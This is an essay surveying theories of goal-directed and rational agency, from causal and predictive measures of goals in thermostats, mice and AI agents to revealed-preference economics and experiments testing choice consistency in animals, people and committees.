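If goals come from a history of natural selection, a thermostat has none, because it has no ancestors. We could appeal to its designer, but then its goal depends on somebody else's mind. A bacterium that chemists assembled from scratch would also have no history of selection, though it might swim exactly like a natural one. And people pursue goals in sport and games that have no direct connection with fitness. DiFrisco and Gawne place such goals in a separate, cognitive category, and so give up on a single account of goals.

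Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for a standard in the present organisation of behaviour instead. They hold that an agent fails when its goals and its patterns of sensing and moving are not coordinated with one another. They apply this to a well-known infant mistake. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant may keep reaching there even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. This approach can explain an error without mentioning ancestors, but it assumes a system with several goals to coordinate, whereas a thermostat has at most one.

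### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

We can also try to find out what a system is aiming at by interfering with it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be no larger, so it isn't blocking the pipe on purpose.

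The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn the change will start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

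Interventions can distinguish between goals that ordinarily produce the same behaviour. The mouse may go right for the cheese, or it may just like the right-hand square. The experimenters could give it the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up, and then change the ice. A mouse that likes the square will adapt its choices to the new ice, while one that cares only about cheese has no reason to. Likewise, a lamp over a tank of plankton can separate light from the predators that normally accompany it. Death does not count as a goal of the organisms that "tend" towards it unless they would change their behaviour to keep dying if their current behaviour stopped leading to death.

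The thermostat fails to adapt if we replace the heater with a cooler. It will switch the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on while the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, but point out that designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. On their view, the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does adapt, and so counts as an agent. They say the same of many AI systems whose training has ended.

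This may be a sensible way to explain where simple devices get their goals, but it makes the verdict depend on where we draw the boundary. It also brings back the puzzle about the plankton. The individual animals follow the light, but if dimmer water became more dangerous than bright water, natural selection might in time produce descendants that swam the other way. The lineage then seems to aim at safety, even though the individual seems to aim at a level of light.

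There are further difficulties:

- The mouse has to be aware of the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn from repeated trials, in which case an individual can pass only if it is able to learn. That is a good deal more than feedback requires.
- The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model leaves out the real goal but includes something that leads directly to it, the method labels that earlier thing as the goal.
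- An intervention may disturb the very capacity it is meant to reveal. Moving the cheese might frighten the mouse so much that it freezes, though it wanted the cheese all along.

Philosophers ran into the last problem earlier, when they tried to define properties such as fragility by what *would* happen to an object. Tugby argues in *The property of goal‐directedness* that defining goal-directedness this way leads to closely similar difficulties, and that it is hard to find a version that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial. Kenton and colleagues' test can still provide good evidence of a goal even if it doesn't work as a definition.

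### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's view by measuring how much the assumption of a goal helps us to predict what a system does. For a single decision between n options, their measure is

MEG = max over q of the average of [log q(d | s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Here s is the situation, d is the action the system takes in it, and q(d | s) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker assigns to that action. The term log(1/n) is the score for guessing at random among the n options. The average is over the system's actual behaviour, and with several decisions the gains add up.

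For each level of success at the supposed goal, MacDermott and colleagues take as a model q the most random behaviour that achieves it. The models range from acting at random to never making a mistake. The measure uses whichever model best predicts the system's behaviour, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Blind guessing scores log(1/2), or about −0.69, so the model's gain over guessing is 0.19. The gain would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese, which is the maximum for one choice between two options, and 0 for a mouse that ignored the cheese.

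If the same mouse were aiming for the left-hand side, we would expect it to go left more often than right. But the cheese is on each side half the time, so the mouse goes left half the time as well, and this goal doesn't help us predict its behaviour. Getting the cheese is a better hypothesis. Getting close to the *smell* of cheese would predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, provided the smell and the cheese always go together.

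The measure also rules out touching the ground as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. Dying eventually is ruled out too, since an organism will die whatever it chooses. Dying *soon* is harder to rule out. Their basic measure gives the same score to a system that always achieves a goal and to one that always avoids it, because both are equally predictable. An animal that did everything possible to stay alive would therefore score as highly for seeking an early death as for seeking a long life. They suggest an optional correction, which gives a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

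A subtler problem is that a different goal may predict an agent's behaviour better than the reward it is maximising, as one of their experiments shows. In a small grid world, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area while the wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The researchers widened the goal area from one square in each direction to four, and each time tested a policy that was optimal for the reward they had set. The score for how well that reward predicted the agent's behaviour fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed at about 35. The agent consistently went to the nearest part of the goal area, so it looked as if only those few squares were its goal.

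MacDermott and colleagues stress that the choice of variables matters as much for their measure as for interventions. Anything that acts in a fixed way gets the highest possible score if we define its "goal" as performing those actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. A system may also look aimless if we never consider its true goal. Their measure describes behaviour only in the conditions observed, so it may not distinguish a real goal from one that merely accompanied it there. They regard interventions as a possible remedy, but they criticise Kenton and colleagues' version because two ways of writing essentially the same causal model can give different answers about whether it contains an agent.

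### Looking inside

If a system's behaviour is consistent with several goals, we might look for the goal inside the system. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an evolved program, written largely in DNA, guides every goal-directed process to its endpoint. Nagel objected that we recognise goal-directed behaviour without seeing any program. Okasha finds this objection unconvincing, since how we recognise something needn't be what makes it what it is. He instead rejects Mayr's view because genes respond to their surroundings too much for the genome to serve as a fixed set of instructions.

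Okasha's preferred candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The state needn't be conscious or belong to a mind. A system might compare it with its actual condition and act to reduce the difference. The system could also represent an unreachable goal, which would explain how the salmon can head for a stream that no longer exists.

This would probably settle many disputes about what a system's goal is, but it would exclude some familiar cases. *E. coli* can climb a gradient by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, so it doesn't need to store a target. A tadpole would qualify only if something in its genome represented the adult frog, and Okasha acknowledges that this is more controversial than representation in a brain. The stronger AI notion would also be less appealing, since people use it largely because they can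 apply it without claiming anything about what a system represents.

### Microbes, plants, cells and thermostats

These disputes don't affect the bare definition, which almost every living thing satisfies. A microbe swims towards oxygen, an insect follows a scent trail, and a bird migrates when the weather turns cold. Okasha also counts cells, the organelles inside them and the vertebrate immune system. A thermostat also meets the definition, with or without a heater.

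Many of the same entities also pursue goals in the sense of Nagel's two properties. If we turn a pot on a windowsill, the plant's shoots bend back towards the light. White blood cells crawl after bacteria by following the chemicals that the bacteria give off. Psychologists who study animal learning reserve the term "goal-directed action" for behaviour that depends on a mental representation of its outcome, so they would not apply it to either of these cases.

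The amount of internal state varies even among things without minds. A thermostat with two thresholds stores one bit, and *E. coli* stores a brief trace of the recent past. The immune system keeps cells that match earlier infections, sometimes for decades, and responds faster when the same infection returns. In Russell and Norvig's terms, it is a learning agent, although it has no thoughts about the infections.

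## What does the economist's rational agent require?

Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent with one another, even if they are unwise. An alcoholic who always chooses gin over food, food over a warm coat, and gin over a warm coat is rational in this sense. In artificial intelligence, by contrast, thermostats and immune systems count as agents because of how they respond to their surroundings.

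### From preferences to utility

The word "preference" has several ordinary meanings, including comparative evaluation and choice ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If you think tea is better than coffee, you are evaluating them, whereas a shopkeeper who asks whether you'd prefer a bag or a box may only want to know which you will take. The mathematics works for both meanings. It starts from *weak preference*: an agent weakly prefers x to y if it either prefers x or is indifferent between the two. Economists usually assume that preferences meet two conditions:

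- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z.

If the number of options is finite, an agent meets both conditions if and only if we can assign each option a number, its utility, such that the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when x's utility is at least as high as y's.

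Suppose Ann chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and an apple over a cherry. One way to assign each fruit a utility is to count the fruits she considers no better than it, including itself. The apple then gets 3, the banana 2 and the cherry 1.

The same method works for any finite set of options. If Ann weakly prefers x to y, then by transitivity she also weakly prefers x to everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as high as y's. If she strictly prefers x to y, then x's count also includes x itself, which y's does not, so it is higher. Completeness ensures we can compare every pair this way.

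Only the order of the numbers matters, as with the rat that chose between pellets, sugar water and plain water, so we can't conclude that Ann likes apples three times as much as cherries. If she instead chooses the cherry over the apple, her choices form a cycle and no numbers fit them.

With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. Suppose Ann always takes the bag with the greater weight of apple, and considers the weight of banana only to break exact ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but if the weights can vary continuously, no utility function represents them. Economists usually add a continuity condition to exclude such cases.

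Indifference also causes a practical problem, because it can make any set of choices consistent. An observer who sees Ann take the cherry over the apple could say that she is indifferent between all three fruits and picks arbitrarily. To test whether she is indifferent, the observer can repeat the offer many times or add a small bonus. If Ann likes grapes and is indifferent between the apple and the cherry, adding a grape to the apple should make her take the apple.

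### Larger menus

Choices between pairs don't determine what someone will choose when there are more options. Ann might make three pairwise choices that fit utilities of 3, 2 and 1, yet take the banana when offered all three fruits. She would then not be maximising those utilities.

Economists rule this out with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Leaving ties aside, if an agent takes x when y is available, the axiom requires that it never take y when x is available. Ann violates it by taking the apple from the pair and the banana from the full bowl.

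If we know what Ann takes from every pair and from all three fruits together, the weak axiom also guarantees transitivity. Suppose she takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry and the cherry over the apple. Whichever fruit she takes from the full bowl, she has rejected it for another fruit in one of the pairs, so she violates the axiom. An observer who had seen only the pairs would find no violation, since Ann faced each pair only once. For incomplete records like this, economists use the *strong axiom*, which forbids any chain of choices that leads back to its starting point.

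Some sensible people violate the weak axiom. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and small ones. No ranking of the three apples produces both choices.

### Adding risk

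In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the theory to lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. This required further assumptions. *Continuity* implies that if Ann prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the cherry, she finds some lottery between the apple and the cherry exactly as good as the banana. *Independence* requires that her preference between two options stays the same when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and a cherry to a coin toss between a banana and a cherry.

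Suppose Ann is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an apple and a 40 per cent chance of a cherry. If we set the cherry's utility at 0 and the apple's at 1, the banana's must be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

We can now predict choices we have never seen Ann make. A 50 per cent chance of a banana, otherwise a cherry, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A 25 per cent chance of an apple, otherwise a cherry, has an expected utility of 0.25. If Ann meets the conditions, she will choose the chance of a banana.

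| Fruit | Ann's utilities | Ann's utilities on another scale | Utilities of someone less keen on bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Banana | 0.6 | 22 | 2 |
| Cherry | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The second column of numbers comes from multiplying Ann's utilities by 20 and adding 10. It predicts the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 were good enough for choices between fruits, but they no longer fit Ann. They put the banana halfway between the other two, so they describe someone who would accept a 50 per cent chance of an apple in its place.

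The figure of 0.6 doesn't measure pleasure. Ann may enjoy bananas nearly as much as apples, or she may enjoy them much less and dislike taking chances. Dietrich and List point out that most economists would find it meaningless to say that her utility in one situation is twice her utility in another. If Ben's utility for a banana is also 0.6 on this scale, it doesn't follow that he enjoys bananas as much as Ann does.

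Outside casinos and laboratories, people seldom know the probabilities. Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey developed versions of the theory that derive an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. If Ann would rather have a ticket that wins an apple if it rains tomorrow than one that wins an apple if it doesn't, the theory assigns her a probability of rain above one half.

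### Intentional action without the psychology

Okasha describes the economist's notion as, in effect, a "de-psychologized" version of intentional agency. Suppose Ann turns down a banana for a 70 per cent chance of an apple. We would normally say she wanted the apple badly enough and believed she had a good chance of getting it. The economist's description has the same structure, with utility in place of desire, probability in place of belief, and maximisation in place of working out what to do. But the economist does not claim that Ann has inner states corresponding to these utilities and probabilities, or that such states caused her choice.

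Whether the economist should omit this claim is disputed. In this debate, *behaviourists* think that preferences and utilities only summarise choices, while *mentalists* think that they are real states of the agent that help to explain its choices.

### The behaviourist case

Economists became suspicious of utility because they had no independent way to observe it. If we say that someone buys apples because they give her utility, but our only evidence for the utility is that she buys them, we have not explained the purchase. Paul Samuelson made this complaint in 1938, writing that utility could no longer explain behaviour except in a circular sense. Economists had already stopped assuming that they could measure utility, and instead analysed which combinations of goods a consumer would be indifferent between. Samuelson still found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in their work, and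 doubted that introspection was a better guide to indifference than to utility.

Historians disagree about how far Samuelson wanted to change the concept of utility. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, presents him as redefining utility as revealed preference to free economics from metaphysics. But Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls the usual picture of the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist misleading. According to Moscati, Samuelson supported the ordinal approach from about mid-1938. This approach keeps utility but uses its numbers only to rank options.

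The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a more radical position in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). In Dietrich and List's summary, only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory, and two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. On this view, a brain scan couldn't refute the claim that the alcoholic maximises utility, because the claim is only about his choices.

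Econlib (2006), discussing an early version of the paper, agrees that findings in one field can't contradict those in another if the fields are about different things. A study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the dispute is over whether economics and psychology are about different things, and Econlib complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to settling this by definition.

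If a preference is just a pattern of choices, it is also hard to see how it could explain those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, considers the objections that such explanations are circular and fail to identify causes. Vredenburgh replies that we should think of explanation as unification, which roughly means accounting for many facts with few assumptions. For example, Ann's utilities for three fruits account for her choices among any number of lotteries between them. This may still not satisfy someone who wants to know what caused a particular choice.

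### The mentalist case

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists already treat preferences as mental states, whatever they say preferences are. In his view, a preference is an agent's judgement that one option is better than another, taking into account everything she considers relevant.

One of his arguments is that we can't correctly infer a person's preferences from her choices without knowing what she believes. Suppose Ann prefers apples but takes a banana because she thinks the apples have run out, though there is one at the bottom of the bag. An observer who knows about the apple would wrongly conclude from her choice that she prefers bananas.

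The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts this point but thinks that behaviourists can accommodate it. Her paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) proposes "a limited mentalism" about which options the agent is choosing between. If Ann thinks the apples have gone, we should model her as choosing between a banana and a cherry. Her preference still consists in what she would choose from those options.

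Another of Hausman's arguments comes from game theory. Suppose Ann gives Ben one of two bowls, and Ben eats one of the fruits in it and leaves her the rest. Which bowl she gives him depends on how she ranks the fruits he might leave, although she will never choose between those fruits. A behaviourist can appeal to what she *would* choose if someone offered them to her. But then she must have a disposition to choose before she makes any choice, and Hausman thinks this disposition is a mental state because it depends on what she would believe. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) also argues that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

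In their main argument, Dietrich and List compare economics with other sciences that accept the existence of things nobody can observe directly. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decision-making contain preferences and beliefs, or at least something that plays their role, so we should provisionally accept that these exist too. Even if economists were justified in using only choices as evidence, their theories could still be about more than choices, just as archaeologists study broken pots to find out how people lived.

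I think this shows that preferences *can* be real mental states, but it is less clear that consistent choices are enough to show that an agent has them. Two machines that take fruit from a tray could make the same choices in different ways. One stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for an apple, a banana and a cherry, and takes the fruit with the highest number. The other stores a list of rules, such as "from an apple and a banana, take the apple". The same utility function describes both machines' choices, but only the first machine contains anything like a ranking. The decision theorist Peter Wakker, whom Dietrich and List cite, calls a model *homeomorphic* if its processes match the real ones and *paramorphic* if only its predictions do. The utility function is a homeomorphic model of the first machine and a paramorphic model of the second.

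The difference could matter if we add a pear to the tray. An engineer needs to give the first machine only one more number, and its choices will stay consistent, but the second machine needs several new rules, which could easily make its choices circular. So the mentalist is right that two explanations can differ even if they agree about every choice so far, but showing that a utility function exists isn't enough to find out which is correct. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg similarly deny that we can learn an agent's degrees of belief and utilities from representation theorems, which derive utilities and probabilities from consistent preferences.

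Dietrich and List rely on a functional account of mental states, on which a state's playing the role of a preference is at least a sign that it is one. Clarke objects in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that such functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If he is right, they are much closer to behaviourism than they appear, and no sharp line separates mentalism from behaviourism. A mentalist could respond by making claims about the processes inside the agent, which would distinguish the two machines. Erik Angner, by contrast, argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference.

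### Which reading should we use?

Behaviourists can apply the theory much more widely. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long deliberation, and that researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys. Behaviourists take preferences only to describe choices, so for them the theory covers all of these cases as long as the choices are consistent. If preferences are evaluations instead, the theory covers only agents that can make them.

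Thoma also thinks that mentalists attribute implausibly detailed mental states to people. I may want coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting. For my preferences to be consistent, they have to rank options as specific as having coffee on a morning with no meeting, when I am not in a hurry and there is enough left for others. I probably don't have a separate attitude to each of these. A simpler explanation is that I like the taste of coffee, want to stay calm and believe that coffee makes me nervous. On Thoma's view, a pattern of behavioural preferences can help us discover these simpler attitudes without being one of them.

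Hausman replies that all theories of choice idealise, and that we can ignore most of this detail when it makes no difference to the decision. That seems reasonable for someone buying a car after weeks of comparison, but less convincing for someone who grabs the nearest cup.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right reading of the theory depends on how we use it. He prefers the mentalist reading for describing how agents behave, but thinks we need the behaviourist reading to say how they *ought* to choose. Dietrich and List agree with him about the descriptive use but find his claim about the normative use more provocative.

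The behaviourist reading is attractive for giving advice because it avoids one objection to telling Ann to maximise expected utility. If utility measures how strongly she desires each outcome, she might reasonably reply that she also cares about avoiding risk. This objection does not arise if utility only summarises her preferences, because anyone whose preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions already maximises expected utility. The advice then amounts to meeting those conditions, though she may still ask why she should.

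This dispute affects how demanding the economic notion is. A rational-choice agent needs no beliefs or desires on the behaviourist reading, whereas on Hausman's mentalist reading it must evaluate its options, which makes it close to an intentional agent. Okasha therefore uses the behaviourist reading in his fourfold division, even though he favours the mentalist one for explaining behaviour. These positions are compatible, since we can classify something as a rational-choice agent by its choices and then ask what makes those choices consistent.

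### Does everything maximise something?

Suppose again that Ann's choices run in a circle. Someone could still defend her by saying that an apple she takes instead of a banana is a different option from an apple she refuses in favour of a cherry. Each fruit appears in two pairs, so there are now six options instead of three. If we assign a utility of 1 to the three she took and 0 to the three she rejected, her choices maximise utility.

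The same trick works for any behaviour. If a stone rolls down a hill, we can assign 1 to rolling and 0 to staying put. Everything would then be a rational-choice agent, and we would learn nothing about a thing by calling it one. We also couldn't predict anything. If we offered Ann an apple and a pear, the apple would be another new option, and her earlier choices would not help us predict whether she would take it.

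The usual reply is that investigators must decide what the options are before looking at the choices, and keep to that decision. If they decide that the options are an apple, a banana and a cherry, Ann's circular choices are inconsistent.

This makes the theory testable but leaves open how finely we should describe the options. Sen's polite guest is inconsistent if we distinguish the apples only by size, but he may be consistent if we also describe the company and the other apples on the plate. Dietrich and List note that we can't tell from the guest's choices alone whether he has complicated preferences about apples in contexts or simple preferences together with a rule of politeness.

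The guest's case still differs from the trick with Ann's fruit. If the guest is being polite, he should take the large apple when he is alone in the kitchen and avoid the largest slice of cake when he is in company. The description "taking the largest one in front of other people" applies to many occasions, so his later choices could show that it doesn't explain his behaviour. If every new menu creates new options, as in Ann's case, no later choice could show that the description is wrong.

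We also need to know which differences the agent can detect. If a rat can't distinguish two sweeteners, taking one on Monday and the other on Tuesday doesn't make it inconsistent. Thoma's condition that the options must match what the agent believes or perceives is therefore useful for animals as well as people. It adds a small psychological requirement to the behaviourist reading, because the agent must be sensitive to the differences between its options even if it has no attitude towards them.

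### What makes an event a choice?

Even after we have fixed the options, we need to know whether something is choosing between them. Suppose a trickle of water always runs down the steepest channel available. If we block that channel, the water runs down the next steepest. Its "choices" are complete and transitive, they satisfy the weak axiom, and we can represent them by giving steeper channels higher utilities. But nobody thinks the water chooses, so consistency can't be what makes an event a choice.

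We could exclude the water by requiring the cause of the selection to be inside the agent, as Dretske does for behaviour in general. This wouldn't exclude the thermostat, but we learn little by treating a thermostat as a chooser. It turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one. If its options are just turning the heater on and turning it off, its choices are inconsistent. If we include the temperature in the description of each option, it never faces the same option in two different menus, so its choices could never be inconsistent.

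Okasha admits that it isn't entirely obvious what choice is, but thinks that many animals with simple nervous systems make choices. A butterfly chooses a plant to lay its eggs on, and a bird chooses a mate. The butterfly can detect differences between plants, something inside it selects one, and it may settle for another if its favourite is missing. This suggests that an entity makes a choice if a process inside it selects among alternatives it can distinguish, and would select another if the first were unavailable. The fruit machines meet this modest test as long as they can tell the fruits apart.

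On a stricter view, choosing means considering the alternatives and forming an intention to take one. If this were correct, only intentional agents could choose, and the economic notion would require the beliefs and desires that behaviourists tried to remove from it. Okasha's claim that the notion has no psychological requirements therefore depends on something like the modest test.

Even that test is hard to apply to microbes. *E. coli* doesn't select its direction after a tumble, but its longer runs up a gradient might count as choosing to keep going rather than turn.

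## Which humans, animals and groups choose consistently?

Economists test whether a shopper chooses consistently by changing prices and budgets and seeing how the purchases change. In the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio, with several colleagues, began doing the same with laboratory animals. *Commodity-choice behavior I* (Kagel, Battalio and Green, 2010), a chapter from a book first printed in 1995, reviews the earliest tests, in which animals chose between different foods or drinks.

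### Budgets for rats and pigeons

In experiments on consumer demand, a rat's income is a fixed number of lever presses per session, and the price of a drink depends on how much each press delivers. If a rat has 110 presses, and each gives either 0.05 cc of root beer or 0.1 cc of quinine water, it can have 5.5 cc of root beer, 11 cc of quinine water or a mixture. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) found that animals consumed more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose, although large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted their behaviour.

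A price rise also makes a consumer poorer, so buying less of the good is only weak evidence of consistency. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes a test that removes this complication. Four pigeons worked for food until each had settled into a routine. The experimenters then halved the food the birds earned for the same work and gave each bird half its usual food for free.

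Suppose a bird has been pecking 4,000 times a session for 100 turns at the feeder, or 40 pecks a turn. It now gets 50 turns without pecking, and each further turn takes 80 pecks, so it can still get 100 turns for 4,000 pecks. If it pecks 5,000 times, it gets 112.5 turns on average. At the old rate, 5,000 pecks would have earned it 125 turns, and it chose 4,000 pecks for 100 turns instead, so pecking more now would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. If it pecks 3,000 times, it gets 87.5 turns, compared with 75 at the old rate. That option wasn't available before, so choosing it is consistent with the bird's earlier choice.

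All four pigeons settled in the range that the axiom allows. Further tests gave the same result at every rate of reward except the highest, where either the birds' behaviour was unstable or their preferences had changed. Kagel and Battalio found it hard to tell which, because each data point there took at least three months to collect.

### Order without an orderly chooser

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises, would hold even if buyers chose at random. For example, shoppers who each divide £12 at random between apples and pears, with every division equally likely, spend an average of £6 on each fruit. At £1 each, that buys six apples and six pears. If the price of apples rises to £2, the shoppers still spend an average of £6 on apples, but that now buys only three.

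The effect remains even if the shoppers are compensated. With an extra £6 each, they can again afford the old average basket, which now costs £18. Random shoppers now buy an average of 4.5 apples and nine pears, so the crowd has moved from the more expensive fruit to the cheaper one, as a consistent shopper would.

The individuals in the crowd can be much less consistent. One of them might buy five apples and two pears when apples cost £2 and pears £1, then two apples and five pears when the prices are swapped. He spends £12 each time, though the other basket would have cost only £9 and left him £3 for more fruit. If he likes having more fruit, no utility function fits both purchases.

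Economists can use an index devised by Sydney Afriat to measure how serious such a lapse is. The shopper's contradiction disappears if we count a rejected basket as an option only when it cost less than three quarters of his budget, so he scores 0.75. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

Random choice is unlikely to explain the pigeons' behaviour, because Kagel and Battalio recorded each bird separately and each bird's choices varied little over the last five days at a given rate of reward. Averages over many individuals are easier to misread. They can make inconsistent individuals look consistent, and Kagel and Battalio point out that aggregate data may also violate the theory of demand even if every individual conforms to it.

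### A worm with 302 neurons

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) tested an animal with a far smaller nervous system. The researchers clamped each worm between two streams so that its head swung from one to the other. One stream carried highly nutritious bacteria and the other carried less nutritious bacteria. A worm swallows by pumping its throat, and electrodes recorded how many pumps it made in each stream over 12 minutes. The price of a food was the number of pumps needed to swallow a given quantity of bacteria, so halving the density doubled the price.

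The worms made a larger share of their pumps in a stream when its food became denser relative to the food in the other stream. If the better food was dilute enough, they made most of their pumps in the poorer one. The researchers tested the worms' choices at seven combinations of densities against the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a version of the strong axiom that allows for ties. They found no violations in the average choices, whether or not the worms had eaten both foods before.

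However, a test with only seven combinations is easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues estimated that worms dividing their pumps at random would pass it 87 per cent of the time. Random choosers would pass a harder test, with eleven combinations, only 6 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't run the harder test, but they estimated from the worms' actual choices that the averages would pass it at least 98 per cent of the time.

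Each worm also faced only one combination, so the experiment couldn't test whether a single worm would choose consistently across all seven. Only the averages across different worms were shown to be consistent, and Becker's argument is most relevant to such averages. Pure randomness can't explain the results, though, because Becker's shoppers spend half their money on each good whatever the prices, whereas the worms responded to price.

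### Circular choices in jays and people

In the autumn of 1997 the biologist Thomas Waite tested whether each of twelve wild gray jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, made transitive choices. The jays could hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes to collect raisins, which they carried off to store. Each tube held one raisin 28 cm in, two raisins 42 cm in or three raisins 56 cm in. Presumably a jay faces more danger from predators the further in it goes. Each bird chose fifty times between each pair of options.

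| Choice | Average share choosing the nearer food | Range across the twelve birds |
|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin or three | 48% | 32–60% |

None of the twelve jays showed the clear preference for one raisin over three that transitivity would require, and five took the three raisins more than half the time. The jays may have followed a simple rule, such as going further in only if the extra reward is large, so that they sometimes took the risk for two extra raisins but not for one.

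The psychologist Amos Tversky had reported a similar pattern in people in 1969. He used five gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He selected eight students who had shown signs of intransitivity in a preliminary session and asked them to choose between each pair of gambles twenty times.

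Most participants tended to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the two prizes were next to each other in size, and the gamble with the better chance of winning when the prizes were far apart. They would choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one, the $4.75 gamble over the $4.50 one, and so on down to $4.00, but then choose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one.

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues disputed this kind of evidence in 2011, arguing that people may have transitive preferences at every moment but change them between trials. Suppose someone ranks three gambles A, B, C on a third of the trials, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She will choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, even though her preferences are transitive on every trial.

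We can rule out this explanation only if her choices break a stricter condition:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If she prefers A to B on 80 per cent of trials and B to C on 80 per cent, she must have both preferences on at least 60 per cent. If her ranking is always transitive, she must also prefer A to C on those trials. The person with three rankings scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary in this way.

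The jays are a borderline case. Their averages give 0.71 + 0.82 − 0.48 = 1.05. Eight of the twelve birds exceed 1, but chance could produce most of these excesses with only fifty choices per pair. Chance does not easily explain the result for one bird, which scored 0.78 + 1.00 − 0.48 = 1.30. The other birds may well have had a transitive ranking on each visit.

This defence preserves transitivity but loses some of the consistency economists wanted. A person whose ranking keeps changing has several utility functions rather than one that describes all her choices, and an observer can't tell which will apply next time.

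### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Groups can choose in circles for the same reason. The French mathematician Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have to agree on one kind of fruit to buy, and they rank the options as follows:

| Member | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Apple | Banana | Cherry |
| Ben | Banana | Cherry | Apple |
| Carla | Cherry | Apple | Banana |

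Ann and Carla outvote Ben to choose apples over bananas. Ann and Ben outvote Carla to choose bananas over cherries, but Ben and Carla outvote Ann to choose cherries over apples. Each member's preferences are transitive, yet no utility function fits the group's choices. If they vote on two fruits and then on the winner against the third, the fruit left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

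Such cycles occur only when members disagree in a particular way. If three people each choose one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. Whether a committee counts as a rational-choice agent therefore depends on its voting rule and on how its members' preferences differ, as well as on whether each member is consistent.

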